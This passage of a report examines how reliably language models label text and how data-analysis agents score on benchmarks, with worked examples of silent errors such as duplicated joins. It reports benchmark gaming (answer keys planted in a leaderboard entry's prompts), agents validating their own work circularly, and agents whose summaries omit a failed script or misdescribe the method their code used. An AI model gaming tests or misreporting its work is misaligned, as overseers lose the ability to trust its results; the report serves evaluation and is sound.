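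The formula requires a classifier that does better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. It also requires accurate estimates of both rates. If the analyst put specificity at 94% rather than 95%, the corrected share would be 3.9%, and at 96% it would be 6.1%.

Classification errors can do more harm when comparing groups, because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose a second group of customers writes in another language and also reports faults in 5% of messages, but specificity is only 90% for this group. The observed share is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14%. With 1,000 messages from each group, the analyst compares about 93 flagged messages with 140. A standard significance test gives a *p*-value of about 0.001, meaning that sampling chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, even though the true rates are equal. Collecting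 more messages would make the false difference look more certain.

The correction formula can widen the false gap between the groups if the analyst uses one specificity for both. With the average of 92.5%, the corrected shares are 2.1% and 7.9%, further apart than the uncorrected ones. Using each group's own specificity gives 5% for both.

The same arithmetic suggests a problem with how DOGE revised its prompt. ProPublica found that when DOGE clarified the prompt in response to earlier errors, it addressed only contracts the model had failed to flag. Such changes tend to raise sensitivity and lower specificity. If the target category is rare, the loss of specificity usually matters more because it affects most of the collection.

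### How often the choice of model changes a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's result. They call it "LLM hacking" when a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not. Deliberate LLM hacking resembles p-hacking, but the manipulation happens when the researcher creates the data, before any statistical test.

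The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a British party manifesto takes a left-wing or right-wing position on the economy. Eighteen models labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers formed 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed no significant difference where the human labels showed one, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

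The best model, GPT-4o, had an error rate of 31%. The smallest models had error rates of about 50%, only slightly better than the 53% expected from random labels. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. Where the human labels showed no difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

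The choice of model or prompt could change the answer to nearly every question. Among hypotheses with no difference in the human data, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false difference for 94.4%, and at least one gave the right answer for 99.2%, so the conclusion depended on the choice for at least 93.6%. With only the seven best models, a false difference was still possible for 69.7%. But these figures come from trying every combination on each hypothesis, which meant at least 90 with all the models and at least 35 with the best seven. Most researchers would try far fewer, so the 31% is a better guide to honest mistakes with the models of that time.

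High accuracy on individual texts gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. On one task, some combinations scored 93% and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Wrong conclusions were most common when the *p*-value was near 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. This is partly because the researchers counted a move from 0.049 to 0.051 as a changed conclusion, even though the evidence is almost the same.

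All 18 models are now old, and they had at most 20 tokens for each answer, which left almost no room for written reasoning. Later research is more favourable to current models, though it measures something different. Nakamura and colleagues took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models and three doctoral students labelled the texts independently using the same instructions, and 165 crowd workers also took part. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, while the crowd workers did considerably worse. Models disagreed most about the texts that divided the students, and a clearer definition increased agreement among both people and capable models.

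Nakamura and colleagues therefore argue that people should not assume the human label is correct when a model disagrees. Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant relationship between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. The two results are compatible because Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, the kind that Nakamura and colleagues found hardest for the models. They also compared whole tasks, while the later study compared individual texts.

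The later study also has weaknesses. The three students wrote it themselves, and they drafted the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, although they got similar results for three studies with the original instructions. More importantly, good agreement does not guarantee a correct comparison between groups. If 5 of 100 texts are true cases, a specificity of 95% produces about 5 false alarms and a specificity of 90% about 10, so a sample of this size can easily miss the kind of gap in specificity that created the false difference above.

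Results also vary widely with the material. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano had average F1 scores between 0.12 and 0.41 against expert labels in the main comparison. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) tested prompts for labelling people's explanations of security flaws in code. Adding definitions of the categories improved the labels significantly, but much further work on the prompts did not. A team therefore can't assume that a model that labels manifestos well will do the same for its own documents, and needs to check a sample of them.

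### Correcting a count with a hand-labelled sample

A fairly small hand-labelled sample can correct a count as well as reveal the error in it. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the model's average over a large collection and adjusts it by the model's average error on a random sample. Let *f*(*X*) be the model's label for a text, with 1 for a fault and 0 for none, and let *Y* be the human label. With *N* texts that only the model labels and *n* that a person labels too, the estimate is:

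estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y* − *f*(*X*))

The first sum covers the *N* texts and the second covers the *n*. In the safety example, the model flags 9.25% of 10,000 messages. A person then labels another 400 drawn at random from the same source. In a typical sample, the person finds 20 faults. The model flags 18 of these and 19 other messages, 37 in all. The average error is (20 − 37)/400, or −4.25 percentage points. Adding this to the model's 9.25% gives the true 5%. The analyst doesn't need to know the model's sensitivity or specificity. For the second group, the model would typically flag 56 of 400 messages, so the adjustment is −9 points and the corrected share is again 5%. Each group needs its own random sample, or one sample large enough to estimate the error in both.

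Removing the bias doesn't necessarily make the estimate precise. The person's 400 labels alone also give an unbiased estimate of 5%, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 1.09 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.16 points, so adding the 10,000 model labels makes the estimate slightly less precise here. The model makes so many false alarms that its errors vary more from text to text than the human labels do.

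Later versions of the method solve this by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight, which falls towards zero if the model's labels are poor. In this example the best weight is about 0.46, and the standard error drops to 0.85 points. Without the model, a person would have to label about 660 messages instead of 400 to get the same precision, so the 10,000 model labels help about as much as 260 more human labels would.

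Design-based supervised learning, from Naoki Egami and colleagues, extends the same idea to regressions and to samples in which some texts are more likely to be chosen than others. It replaces each label with a corrected value:

corrected value = *f*(*X*) + (*R*/*π*) × (*Y* − *f*(*X*))

*R* is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and *π* is the probability of choosing that text for labelling. If the probability is 4%, each error the person finds counts 25 times, because it represents errors in about 25 similar texts. The corrected values for single texts can look absurd, such as −24, but their averages are right. A researcher can also label more of the difficult texts and account for this through *π*.

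Baumann and colleagues explain that the method works however biased the model's labels are, provided that the researcher knows *π* for every text and it is never zero. Checking only flagged messages breaks this condition, because the faults the model missed have no chance of being selected. The basic form of prediction-powered inference is stricter and requires the labelled texts to be a simple random sample from the same population as the rest. Last year's labels therefore can't be used if customers have since begun to complain about a new product. With either method, a team that rewrites the prompt until the model agrees with the hand-labelled sample needs a fresh sample for the correction, because the model's errors on the old one are no longer typical.

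Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. If two careful people would label a message differently, the methods correct the count towards the labeller's reading. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead, using disagreement among models to estimate how many texts are ambiguous. Comparing models in this way would not reveal a mistake that they all share.

Baumann and colleagues tested several ways of using human labels. Without a statistical correction, adding human labels to the model's still left false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. Confidence-driven inference, a related method that concentrates human labelling on texts where the model is likely to be wrong, brought the rate down to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, it missed many more real differences, with a miss rate up to 60 percentage points higher than without a correction.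 On average, analysing 1,000 human labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%. Better models would make the corrections more useful, since the gain in precision depends on how closely the model's labels match the human ones.

None of these methods corrects the labels of individual texts. After the correction, the company knows that about 5% of its messages report a fault, but about half of the flagged messages are still false alarms. Someone still has to read the document to decide a single case, such as whether to cancel a particular contract.

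## How often agents reach the right answer

A good score for labelling text is weak evidence that a whole analysis is right, because extraction is only one of the steps that can go wrong. Researchers test whole analyses by giving agents complete questions with known answers. In most of the main tests from mid-2026, the best agents got between half and two-thirds of the questions right on a single attempt. How well these scores reflect an agent's performance at work depends on how the researchers chose the questions and graded the answers.

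### What a test consists of

Each test item has five parts. The task is a question or instruction in ordinary language, the data is what the agent may examine, and the tools are what it may use, such as SQL and Python. The reference answer is the answer counted as correct, usually the output of a query or program that people have checked. The grading rule determines whether the agent's answer matches it. For the question about five-star books, the reference answer is a list of titles that the researchers worked out from the data before hiding each book's language in prose. A script checks whether every title appears in the agent's reply.

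Most of the tests described here mark an answer as right or wrong, but a scoring rule can also give partial credit. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for monthly loan figures for each user. The score, between 0 and 1, depends on how far the agent's numbers are from the correct ones.

An agent can answer the same question differently each time, so testers usually run it more than once. Pass@1 is the probability that one attempt is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is. If *c* of *n* attempts were correct, the estimate is:

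pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only wrong answers. Suppose an agent gets 2 of 5 attempts right. Pass@1 is 1 − 3/5, or 40%. Of the 10 possible pairs of attempts, 3 contain two wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Pass@4 is 100%, because only three attempts failed and any group of four must include a success.

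A high pass@5 is useful if there is a way to identify the correct attempt, such as a test that the right program must pass. Someone who asks for last month's revenue and gets five different figures usually has no such test, so pass@1 is more relevant to them.

### The Data Agent Benchmark

Ma and colleagues spent about two months conducting and analysing interviews with six enterprises that were building data agents, in industries from finance to food services. Four difficulties came up repeatedly. The question about five-star books involves three: scattered data, mismatched identifiers and answers buried in text. The fourth is that many questions require specialist knowledge. For example, an analyst has to know to calculate a share's volatility from adjusted closing prices, which allow for splits and dividends.

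The companies' data was confidential, so the researchers took public data and damaged it to resemble the data they had heard about. The benchmark has 104 questions on 17 datasets, stored in four database systems. Two people wrote each question and its reference answer. Reviewers solved every question independently and reworded the ambiguous ones until everyone agreed.

The main experiment tested GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simpler harness. Each agent tried every question five times, with a description of the databases and hints about the damage. GPT-5.5 had the highest average accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1), at 57%, followed by Gemini at 52% and Claude at 48%. Even when one correct answer in five attempts was enough, the best agent solved only 70% of the questions.

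These averages give each dataset equal weight, so three questions about books count as much as thirteen about customer records. Giving each question equal weight would put GPT-5.5 at about 55%. Its scores varied widely by dataset. It answered every question about local businesses and stock indexes correctly on all five attempts, but scored 18% on software vulnerabilities. No agent answered a question about patents correctly on any attempt.

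Removing the hints changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The hints helped with a set of government contracts, where agents without them never discovered that the identifiers were damaged, stopped early and returned wrong answers. On one question about customer records, however, a hint led an agent to change a correct answer. The hint described damage that affected other questions in the same dataset, and the agent took it as a sign that it had made a mistake.

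### Why the answers were wrong

Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 196 failed attempts, using categories that two of the researchers had drawn up. Of the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, GPT-5 attributed 57% to faulty implementation, 31% to a wrong plan and 11% to the wrong data. In one wrong plan, an agent took the average rating of each book in a decade and averaged those, instead of averaging the ratings from all the reviews. In one case of wrong data, an agent looked for a book's language in the "description" column instead of the "details" column.

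It is uncertain how many of the wrong answers came from planning and how many from implementation. When one of the researchers checked 30 attempts, the researcher's labels matched GPT-5's exactly in 20. A second model, GPT-5.4, attributed 44% of the wrong answers to implementation and 42% to planning. The two models agreed only moderately on these categories after allowing for chance, but both attributed only a small minority of the wrong answers to using the wrong data.

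Many of the implementation errors came from regular expressions, the agents' usual method for reading text. In a cancer dataset, a pattern that searched for MALE also matched the last four letters of FEMALE, so it assigned some patients the wrong sex. Agents failed the patent questions partly because the dates came in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and no agent wrote a pattern that covered every form.

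Agents also often wrote a plan first and kept to it even after the data contradicted it, according to hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents*, which summarises a talk by Shreya Shankar, one of the benchmark's creators.

### Newer results

Stronger models have since replaced all three. EPIC Data Lab's *What is the Data Agent Benchmark?* invites other teams to submit their own agents' results to a public leaderboard. It describes the original version, which has 54 questions from 12 datasets, so scores on that version are not comparable with the 57%. On the same 12 datasets, Ma and colleagues' published results work out to 63% for GPT-5.5, 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026 a developer, esagduyu (2026), in *[Leaderboard] LabRat (Claude Sonnet 4.6)*, submitted a score of 58% for the same Claude model in a different harness.

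Suraj-gameramp (2026), in *[Leaderboard] SCRIBE (Actioneer)* reported a much higher score that month, 83.87% for Claude Opus 4.7 in a harness with separate planning and reviewing steps. Ruiying Ma, who helps run the leaderboard, read the logs and found reference answers in the prompts. One prompt contained the exact record to return, labelled "verified against gold" (the answer key). On another question, the agent had found a copy of the labelled data on the developer's computer. The developer removed these aids and reran the affected questions, which lowered the score to 71.99%. The agent now failed all five attempts at one question whose prompt had contained the answer. Ma then found more such hints in the new prompts and declined to publish either score.

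The most recent comparable results come from a different test, introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), which has 80 private questions about real spreadsheets and documents, such as reports on health spending. The company, which tests AI models independently, ranks them by how many questions they get right on all five attempts. Claude Opus 5 led in August with 54%. By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 62.5%, or 50 of the 80 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*. Over the same period, the best pass@1 rose from 66% to 71.3%, the latter scored by Inkling 2 Small.

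In the August results, Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were also concentrated on certain questions. It was right on 64% of single attempts, but over five attempts it got 41% of the questions right every time and 19% wrong every time. If it had the same chance on every question, it would have got about 11% right every time and nearly all of them right at least once. Asking again could expose a mistake on the remaining 40%, where the answers varied, but on the 19% a user might see the same wrong answer five times. Artificial Analysis found that models had committed early to a wrong source or interpretation in 57% of the failures it classified, which may partly explain the repeated errors.

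### Documents, desktops and websites

Three other tests cover work that the Data Agent Benchmark leaves out. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a folder of tables, documents and sometimes videos. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) has agents operate an ordinary desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2025) sends agents to websites to find the data themselves. The tasks, models and grading rules all differ, so the scores below don't show which kind of work is hardest.

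| Test | Tasks | Best agent tested | Agent's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSpace (August 2026) | 410, using files in a folder | Grok 4.5 | 66.3% | – |
| DSAgentBench (August 2026) | 275, on a Linux desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.7% | 85.1% |
| WebDS (2025, with later results) | 870, on 29 websites | Browser Use with GPT-5.1 | 22.2% | about 90% |

In one DataSpace task, the agent must find which investment funds beat their benchmark and also triggered a risk alert. The alert rule is in a video, the benchmarks in a long PDF and the daily prices in a database. The agent has to return a complete table, and a script compares every row and column with the reference. All six models scored 2 to 14 percentage points lower on tasks that required several kinds of file, and 10 to 20 points lower on tasks that required a join. Other features of the tasks may partly explain these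 differences.

Li and colleagues also ran one model, MiMo-V2.5, in five harnesses to measure how much the harness matters. It solved 31% of the tasks in Smolagents, 35% in Codex, 39% in the researchers' own harness, 45% in Claude Code and 46% in Grok Build. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. This limits the comparison of the three models in the Data Agent Benchmark, because each ran in a different harness.

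The researchers then examined 136 of Grok 4.5's failures, and only three came from choosing the wrong source. This result and the low share of data errors in the Data Agent Benchmark seem to conflict with OpenAI's experience that finding the right table is often the hard part. The likely reason is that OpenAI's agent searches tens of thousands of tables, whereas a typical DataSpace folder holds 20 files and the Data Agent Benchmark describes the databases in the prompt.

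DSAgentBench tests how well agents use a desktop as well as how well they work with data. Agents see screenshots, with or without a structured list of the buttons and menus, and click and type to operate programs such as Visual Studio Code. They get 15 actions per task by default, though raising the limit to 50 made little difference in a test with GPT-4o. GPT-5 came second with 29.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the version before the winner, scored 9.2%. Nearly all the open-source models' failures came from mishandling the screen. An agent that runs code directly can avoid much of this difficulty, so the scores are a poor guide to how it would do on the same analyses.

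WebDS tasks include comparing university enrolment with national trends and posting disease statistics on a forum. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that went to the website of the American Physical Therapy Association instead of the American Public Transportation Association. Another could not get an artist's number of releases from a music database, so it used a Wikipedia figure based on a different way of counting. A browsing agent using GPT-4o solved about 80% of the tasks on an earlier web test but only 13% on WebDS. The size of the gap between agents and people is uncertain because the six human participants worked only on tasks with reference answers, while the agents' scores also cover open-ended tasks that a language model graded.

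### Cause and correlation

All these tests consist largely of questions about what the data contain, such as totals, rankings and lists. Managers and researchers often want to know what would happen if they changed something, and correct arithmetic alone cannot answer that. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests whether agents can distinguish between these two kinds of question.

In one artificial example, irrigation increases soil erosion, but farmers are more likely to irrigate soil that lets water through, and such soil erodes less. A simple comparison of irrigated and dry fields would therefore make irrigation look less harmful than it is. Adjusting for soil type would help, but the dataset has no column for it. The agent has to work out which of the available columns it should not adjust for, or whether it can estimate the effect at all.

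Leban and colleagues generate the data from a causal model they built, so they know the true effect. Each agent gets a story about how the variables influence one another, a table of often noisy data, and a question. Some questions cannot be answered from the data, and on those the agent gets credit only for declining to answer.

In an exam of 100 tasks that each agent took three times, GPT-6 Astra averaged 96% on the roughly 34 tasks with a right or wrong answer, including decisions about when to decline. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both averaged 81%. With so few tasks, the gap is about five tasks. But on numerical estimates, GPT-6 Astra's typical error was about the same as that of GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights.

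The 96% result is strong evidence that a current model can reason from a stated set of causes. But in this test, the agent is given a story that describes which variables affect which, and the researchers check that story against the model that generated the data. A company's agent would have to work out those relationships from documents and general knowledge, and it could not discover from the sales table an important cause that everyone had overlooked.

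### Flaws that make agents look better

Models learn from public web pages, which may include a test's questions and answers. This is called contamination, and it lets a model recall an answer instead of working it out. Ma and colleagues cut off internet access during their tests because one dataset's labels were available online, but this can't remove what a model has already learned. Artificial Analysis keeps its questions private to prevent contamination, and Leban and colleagues can generate a new exam whenever they need one.

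DSGym (2026), a framework for training and testing data science agents, reports that models can solve a substantial share of the tasks in existing tests without using the data files. For example, a model may know the usual findings from a famous dataset or guess the most likely answer from the wording. Such answers don't show how the agent would handle a company's unpublished records.

Lenient grading also raises scores. The grading scripts in the Data Agent Benchmark check whether a reply contains the correct answer, but not whether it also contains wrong ones. In principle, an agent that listed every book in the database would pass the question about five-star books. Ma and colleagues accepted this because detecting the extra errors would have required people or another language model to read every reply.

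The choice of questions in the Data Agent Benchmark probably also helps agents. It leaves out open-ended questions such as "why are my sales going down?" because they have no single stable answer. Its reviewers removed ambiguity from the remaining questions, although working out what a colleague means is a large part of an analyst's job. Agents in this benchmark also start each question afresh, whereas in LongDS-Bench their accuracy fell sharply as a session went on.

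Many leaderboard scores come from the people who built the agent. Ma could find the answers in Suraj-gameramp's prompts only because the developer had supplied full logs. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard*, which covers another data analysis test, initially lists every new entry as unvalidated.

### Flaws that make agents look worse

When a reference answer is wrong, an agent that answers correctly usually loses credit. Such mistakes are common in tests of text-to-SQL systems. Ma and colleagues cite an audit that found annotation errors in 52.8% of the items in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow. Not every error changes the answer, but with rates this high, a difference of a few points between two systems means very little. Ma and colleagues say that the errors inflate accuracy. This can happen if a system makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the references,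 perhaps because it learned from similar examples.

A reference answer can also depend on a choice that the question doesn't specify. In the exchange about Suraj-gameramp's entry, Ma gives an example from the Data Agent Benchmark itself, a question about the average rating of a group of businesses. Averaging all the reviews together gives 3.547, the reference answer, while averaging each business's reviews first and then averaging the results gives 3.497. An agent that used the second method would fail, although its calculation was correct and many analysts might have done the same.

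Strict format rules have a similar effect. In 60 of the 136 DataSpace failures that Li and colleagues examined, Grok 4.5 had found the needed result but added or left out columns in the final table. If all 60 counted as correct, its score would rise from 66% to 81%. Counting them all would be too generous, since a missing column may be the one the user wanted, but a person could ignore an extra column.

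A weak harness can make a model score below its ability. In the test covered by Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, agents reproduce the results of published papers. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in the testers' earlier harness, and better still after they corrected some grading errors by hand. They then declared the test solved. Safety filters can also lower a model's score. In CausalDS, Claude Fable 5.1 gave valid answers to only 35 of 39 numerical tasks because its provider's filter blocked some requests.

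A company can reduce several of these problems by testing agents on its own questions. Al Brown of the database company ClickHouse has released a harness for this. In *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, Brown (2026) used it to put 201 questions to models connected to ClickHouse's own data warehouse. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 76.6%, and running all the questions cost $52. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11 points lower, and its run cost $1. The scores apply only to that warehouse, and another company would have to write and check reference answers for its own data.

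## Errors that produce a plausible result and no warning

A benchmark can mark an answer wrong because someone has already worked out the right one. When a manager asks a new question about last month's sales, there is no known answer to check against, so people notice a mistake only if the result looks odd. Most wrong answers in the Data Agent Benchmark came from a bad plan or faulty code, and either can produce a final number that shows no sign of the error.

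A silent error is a mistake that produces a plausible result and no error message. A crash is easier to deal with because the program stops and prints a message that the agent can act on. Someone who looks for the source of an invented fact, such as a quotation that appears in no document, will not find one. The same check usually misses a silent error, because the agent ran a real query on real data and the number in the report matches the output.

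Some surprising numbers come from defensible choices, such as the two ways of averaging business ratings in the Data Agent Benchmark. Whether a choice is defensible depends on the question. Ignoring refunds is reasonable if the user asked for gross sales, but an error if they asked how much money the company kept.

### Why software tests miss them

Programmers usually test code by giving it an input for which they know the correct output. A function that adds up orders passes if it returns 150 for orders of 100 and 50. This shows that the function adds correctly, but if the agent later gives it the wrong orders, or the same order twice, the total will be wrong even though the code works as intended.

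*The path toward Data Scientist Agents that enterprises can trust in production*, a newsletter post from the data science software company Probabl, gives the lack of a pass-or-fail signal as one reason why agents have changed programming more than data science. A coding agent can use test results to decide whether to keep working, but data science often has no equivalent.

An agent can write checks for its own work, but a check can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. If the agent thinks a column is in dollars when it is in cents, it will write the test for dollars too. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) analysed 249 failed runs to find out why agents submit incorrect code that has passed their own checks. The tasks came from finite element analysis, which engineers use to simulate things such as how a beam bends. Claude Opus 5, in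 a simple harness, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 96.5% of the tasks, but succeeded all three times on only 77.1%. So on about a fifth of the tasks, the agent could write correct code but did not do so every time.

Circular validation, in which a check depends on the thing it is supposed to test, seems to be common. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found it in 69% of 800 runs by research agents using eight models.

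### A join that counts orders twice

Suppose customer A has placed orders of 100 and 50, and customer B has placed one of 200. The total is 350. The manager also wants a contact name beside each order, so the agent joins the orders to a table of contacts. That table lists two people for A, Ana and Ben, and one for B, Chloe. A join returns a row for every matching pair, so each of A's orders appears twice:

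| Customer | Order amount | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Ana |
| A | 100 | Ben |
| A | 50 | Ana |
| A | 50 | Ben |
| B | 200 | Chloe |

The amounts now add up to 500. The query is valid, every row is accurate, and the addition is correct. But the agent mistakenly treated each row as an order, when each row after the join is an order paired with a contact.

The total is 43% too high, but the average order falls from about 117 to 100. The joined table also puts customer A ahead of B by 300 to 200, when B is really the bigger customer, with 200 to A's 150. If only a few of a company's thousands of customers had a second contact, the total might rise by 1% or 2%, which few people would question.

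The agent could have caught the duplicated orders by counting rows, since three orders went into the join and five rows came out. But a row count can miss duplicates if the join also drops rows. If a third customer had two orders and no listed contact, an inner join would drop both orders, so five orders would go in and five rows would come out. Comparing the total order amount before and after the join would catch either problem, unless the duplicated and dropped amounts happened to be equal.

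Some repairs only hide the mistake. The agent could tell the database to add each distinct amount once, which gives the correct 350 here only because the three amounts differ. If B's order had been for 100, the same query would have returned 150 instead of the correct 250. A better fix is to calculate the total from the orders table alone, or to keep one contact per customer before joining.

### Missing values, units and filters

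Blanks cause silent errors because tools handle them differently. Most tools ignore blanks when averaging, so the ratings 4, 5 and a blank average 4.5. If an earlier step replaced blanks with zeros, the average is 3. Less obviously, if an agent writes a SQL query to keep orders whose status is not "cancelled", the query also drops every order with a blank status, because SQL treats the comparison with a blank as unknown rather than true.

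Unit errors are most dangerous when they affect only part of the data. If every amount is in cents instead of dollars, the total is a hundred times too large and someone will probably notice. But if one shop out of forty reports in euros and the others in dollars, the total is slightly wrong and looks normal.

Mistakes in filters often occur at the boundary. "After 1 March" and "on or after 1 March" differ by one day of data and, in code, by a single character.

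An agent can also calculate a number correctly but misinterpret it. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) describes an agent that measured how well a company had forecast delivery times. The agent misread the direction of its coefficient and called the forecasts "well-calibrated" when they were consistently biased.

### Repeating a published eye study

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) describes a test in which a team at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital had an agent redo an analysis whose results and code were already public. The data were records of 7,802 eyes treated for a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The team ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three products: the ordinary chat window, Claude Code and the more autonomous Cowork. In nine of the 27 runs, the agent only proposed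 research questions. In another nine, it was given a clinical aim, then wrote and carried out its own analysis plan. In the remaining nine, it followed a plan the researchers had drafted. It finished 17 of the 18 analyses.

One part of the analysis measured how long patients took to reach good vision, defined as reading at least 70 letters on an eye chart. The published study included 5,978 eyes. In seven of the nine runs where the agent followed its own plan, it included only 5,794 because it used a strict inequality where the original did not. The agent made this mistake in all six runs in the chat window and Claude Code, so repeating the analysis in either product would not have exposed it.

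Losing the 184 eyes barely changed the main estimate, a median time of about two years. This makes the error less harmful here but harder to find, since a reader who checked only the median would conclude that the analysis was sound.

The researchers' more detailed plan fixed the filter in seven of the eight runs that finished, but a new error appeared. In the plan, they told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model and explained why, yet every run that adopted the plan's data structure included it anyway. In the published analysis, every five additional letters an eye could read at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43%. Four of the eight runs estimated this increase at only 22% to 26%, while the other four came close to the published figure.

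Four of the runs with the agent's own plan also reported the effect per letter instead of per five letters, giving an increase of 7.5%. This figure is correct, since 1.075 to the fifth power is about 1.44, but a doctor used to the standard unit could mistake it for a much weaker effect.

In one run, an error made the model look better. The agent switched from R to Python and split the patients' histories into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The model's concordance, which measures how often it ranks two patients in the right order, rose from 0.749 to 0.867. The same run reversed another finding. The agent noticed that the result was strange, writing that better starting vision was "paradoxically associated" with keeping good vision for less time, but it presented this as a discovery instead of looking for a bug.

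Of the 17 written summaries, eight were fully satisfactory, seven had a minor problem and two contained errors that mattered clinically. One of the two claimed that a drug was superior when the published study had found no such effect. In another run, the agent's first script crashed, and the summary described the corrected second script without mentioning the change.

These results come from one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned. The published analysis is also an imperfect standard, because it assumed that some of the factors had a constant effect over time, and the data violated that assumption. None of the agent's original runs tested this assumption either, but when the researchers later told the agent to run such diagnostics, it did so in 17 of 18 runs.

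### Changes in how a figure was reported

Official statistics often change definition partway through a series. Suppose a clinic counted visits until 2021 and has counted patients since. If the figure drops from 1,200 to 800, a chart shows a fall of one third, although the same people may be coming just as often. The column keeps the same name, and every number in it is correct under the definition used at the time.

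Nesta's *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* reports a direct test of this problem. Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, turned its own past projects into tasks for Claude. In one, the agent had to combine a stack of messy administrative spreadsheets into a single dataset. When the definitions stayed the same, every run succeeded. Nesta then used a series whose reporting and methodology changed in the middle, and varied how much it told the agent:

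| What the agent knew about the change | Runs that handled it correctly |
|---|---|
| Deal with any changes in reporting "as appropriate" | None |
| The year of the change | About 20% |
| Exactly how the definition changed | All |

Even the vaguest instruction warned the agent that there might be a change, yet every run returned what Nesta calls "a clean, confident, wrong dataset". The last row shows that the agent had no trouble writing the code for the adjustment. It struggled to work out what had changed, which may require documents or experience beyond the spreadsheets. The success rate was around 20% to 30% on other open-ended jobs that needed such knowledge, including matching and aggregating records.

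Nesta also asked the agent to redo a difference-in-differences analysis. This method estimates the effect of a policy by comparing the change in a group it affected with the change in a group it did not. It works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the policy. Nesta's analysts had concluded that the data violated the method's core assumptions. The agent did not reach that conclusion in any run, even when its model and estimates were nearly identical to theirs. It raised concerns in some runs, but in most it presented the evidence as reassuring or inconclusive.

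In another task, the agent gave a plausible description of how it had measured each model's contribution to a combined prediction, but the code used a different, invalid method. Someone who read only the description would have had no reason to object.

Nesta ran these tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and later on Claude Fable 5, with "no visible shifts in results". This is some evidence that better models alone do not solve the problem, although Nesta does not report the number of runs. The agent did very well on tasks with a clear measure of success. For example, it beat Nesta's human benchmark in every run when asked to build a classification model.

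### Correct code for the wrong statistical test

Statistical tests have conditions too, and software will run a test whether or not the data meet them. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer research. The question was whether tumours with more mutations also had higher purity, meaning a larger share of cancer cells in the sample. A few patients with extreme values made the relationship highly significant in a linear regression. A test that uses only the patients' rank order, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant relationship. GPT-5.4 identified the outliers but still ran the regression and reported a relationship.

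This example comes from P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks in economics, biology and medicine. Each task gives the agent a hypothesis and a dataset but no method. The agent has to choose a test, run it in R, report a *p*-value and decide whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level. The reference answers come from published papers and teaching materials. The researchers reran the analyses, and experts reviewed them. The 222 hard tasks require careful modelling or contain data problems that the researchers added, such as outliers.

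GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion on 92.9% of the 203 easy tasks and 58.3% of the hard ones. A coin toss would be right about half the time. Miao and colleagues also applied a stricter standard that required the *p*-value to be close to the reference. If the reference was 0.04, a *p*-value from roughly 0.011 to 0.05 would pass. GPT-5.4 met this standard on 64.7% of the easy tasks and 30.5% of the hard ones, so nearly half of its correct conclusions on the hard tasks had a *p*-value too far from the reference.

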